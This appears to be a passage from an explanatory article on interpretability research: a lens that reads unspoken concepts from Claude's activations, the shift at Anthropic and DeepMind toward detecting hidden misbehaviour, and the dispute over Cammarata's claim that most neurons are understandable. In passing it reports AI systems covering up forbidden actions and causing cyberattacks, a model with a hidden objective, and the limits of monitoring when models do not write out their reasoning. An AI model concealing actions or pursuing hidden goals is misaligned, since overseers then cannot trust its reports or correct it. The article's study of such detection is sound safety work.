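The words in the lens account for at most a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test how much the rest matters for reasoning, the researchers built a separate representation of each unspoken concept by averaging activations from prompts that implied it in different ways. They split this representation into a part that the lens could express and a remainder. Swapping the lens part changed the answer in 61% of 90 prompts, although that part was much smaller. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the model from re-creating the new concept in the lens's directions.

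This is good evidence that multi-step reasoning passes through words the lens can find, but not all of the model's computation does. The researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside the model. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. A computation that the model has performed often enough in training may never appear in the lens, and the researchers warn that a harmful behaviour learned this thoroughly could also go unnoticed.

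They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to write. The most thorough version of this removal reduced performance on multi-step questions almost to zero but barely affected performance on multiple-choice tests or at judging whether a text was positive. On school mathematics problems, the removal did much less damage when Claude wrote out its working. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that writing out the steps replaces work the model would otherwise do internally. This helps explain why monitoring gets harder when a model no longer needs to write the steps down.

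The lens found some of what safety researchers look for. In certain tests of Claude's behaviour, the lists included "fake" and "fictional", and removing those concepts sometimes led to harmful behaviour that the model hadn't otherwise shown. The lens also found "reward" and "bias" in the model with the hidden objective, and "secretly" and "trick" in a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code.

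But the lens can list only single tokens. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears as two separate words that the reader has to connect. A concept without a simple name may not appear at all. The lists also don't show how concepts relate. A list with "engineer", "blackmail" and "refuse" would fit either a model that plans to refuse to blackmail an engineer or one that plans to blackmail an engineer who refuses something.

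The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, either because the model hasn't yet formed any concepts it could put into words or because the lens can't detect them that far from the output. The researchers also can't make sense of some lists from later layers. They consider the lens useful for flagging conversations, since it needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer and each model's tables have to be computed only once, but they don't claim it is sufficient for monitoring.

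The two methods therefore suit different stages of an investigation. A developer could run the lens on many conversations, study a few of them with a natural language autoencoder, and test the resulting explanation by changing activations or searching the training data. Outsiders can't use either method on Claude or GPT-6 without the developer's help.

### Anthropic follows DeepMind

In his update of 3 December, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had historically aimed to understand models completely by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact. Over the past year it had shifted towards work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind had announced a similar change a year earlier.

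The team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that a model doesn't mention in its text, and on tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes. Lindsey gives several reasons, including that written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring and that Claude and other AI systems have already caused incidents that need explaining. The incidents include cyberattacks on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators often need to know what drove a model's decision at a particular moment, and its activations may reveal this better than its later account.

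Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models reason and how they apply their training to new situations, so the new priorities don't mean that it considers complete understanding impossible. But an investigator can find the cause of one incident, such as the replies in Russian, without explaining most of the model. DeepMind and Anthropic had both just decided to put such problems first when a researcher at another company argued that models might be much easier to understand than either had assumed.

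### Are nine neurons in ten already clear?

That researcher was Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, who had helped start OpenAI's 2023 project to explain GPT-2's neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, Cammarata now thinks that the image-model neuron that responds to both cats and cars detects a V shape they share.

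Cammarata also reports new experiments with InceptionV1. Researchers had found almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99–100% of the neurons in that layer. He concludes that the neurons had been hard to understand because of the original design, not because the network lacked room for separate concepts.

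Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight Chinese model. A neuron's value can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction, or "pole", separately. He estimates that about 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with trillions of weights.

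The 90% depends a good deal on what counts as one job. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and weakly to other sea voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata regards these as offshoots of one concept, and calls the process that produces them recursive generalization. Another neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The history explains the neuron's behaviour, but someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily have counted two jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with such choices and with how many weak responses the researcher includes. He considers it a rough guide and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

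In 2023, by contrast, the median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. The two results aren't directly comparable because the models and rating methods differed. They would be easier to reconcile if independent raters scored neurons from Qwen3-32B and an older model by the same rules, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) cites Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised a model's prediction error by 2.9%. The experiment used a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its weights for each token. The result suggests that a researcher could concentrate on relatively few active neurons, though a 2.9% increase in error is larger than it sounds. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of weights lowers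 the error by about 5%. By that rule, the increase is roughly equivalent to removing a third of a model's weights. This comparison is only approximate, because the rule came from older models of a different design. testingthewaters also points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether such findings apply to those companies' unpublished architectures.

The essay attracted a lot of interest. *Media Monitor* reports that one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire benefits if companies believe its approach works, which is another reason to want independent ratings.

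### Less than 0.01%

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the leading models, *Media Monitor* reports. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be right despite the apparent contradiction, because knowing what a neuron responds to is much easier than knowing how the network computes with it.

Two layers of 1,000 neurons each have a million connections between them if every neuron in one connects to every neuron in the other. A researcher who had good descriptions of 900 neurons in each layer, and had worked out what 100 of the connections contribute to the model's answers, could describe 90% of the neurons but explain only 0.01% of the connections. The descriptions would make it easier to study connections between the described neurons, but they wouldn't show why the model gave a particular answer.

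Chris Potts of Stanford, who had earlier defended interpretability against its sceptics, called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. "Hunch" seems too harsh for the results on InceptionV1, which other researchers can check by examining the improved model. It is fairer for the largest language models, where Cammarata's figures are preliminary. Potts also has a point about the remaining work, because even if superposition turns out to be a minor problem, researchers still have to explain how millions of neurons work together.

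Olivia Guest and colleagues argue that there is no mystery, because the mechanism is already known, and that talk of mystery misleads people. They are right about the mechanism in one sense, because anyone with a model's weights can carry out every multiplication and get the same result. Their warning is also useful for users who regard chat models as magical. But knowing the arithmetic was not enough for Anthropic to explain why Claude answered English questions in Russian. The researchers had to find out what the activations represented and which training examples were responsible, and nobody has done this for most of a model's behaviour.

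These writers disagree partly because they want different things from an explanation. Cammarata counts neurons whose role a person can describe, while Guest and colleagues are satisfied with knowing the kind of calculation a model performs. Hilton's figure makes sense only by a much stricter standard, closer to explaining everything the network does. For safety, the useful standard is somewhere in between, because a developer needs to predict when a model will misbehave but doesn't need to understand every weight. No one has yet shown that a list of well-described neurons makes such predictions possible.

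Barez and colleagues reviewed the field in November 2026 and asked whether understanding how models work makes them safer. They write of neural networks that "we do not understand how they work or reliably control what they do." They find it unclear whether current mechanistic methods are good enough to deal with dangerous failures that ordinary tests miss, and recommend treating interpretability as one method among many. They also warn that a partial or incorrect explanation can create false confidence. This risk is greater with a fluent description from a natural language autoencoder than with a list of numbers, because the description can sound right even when it is wrong.
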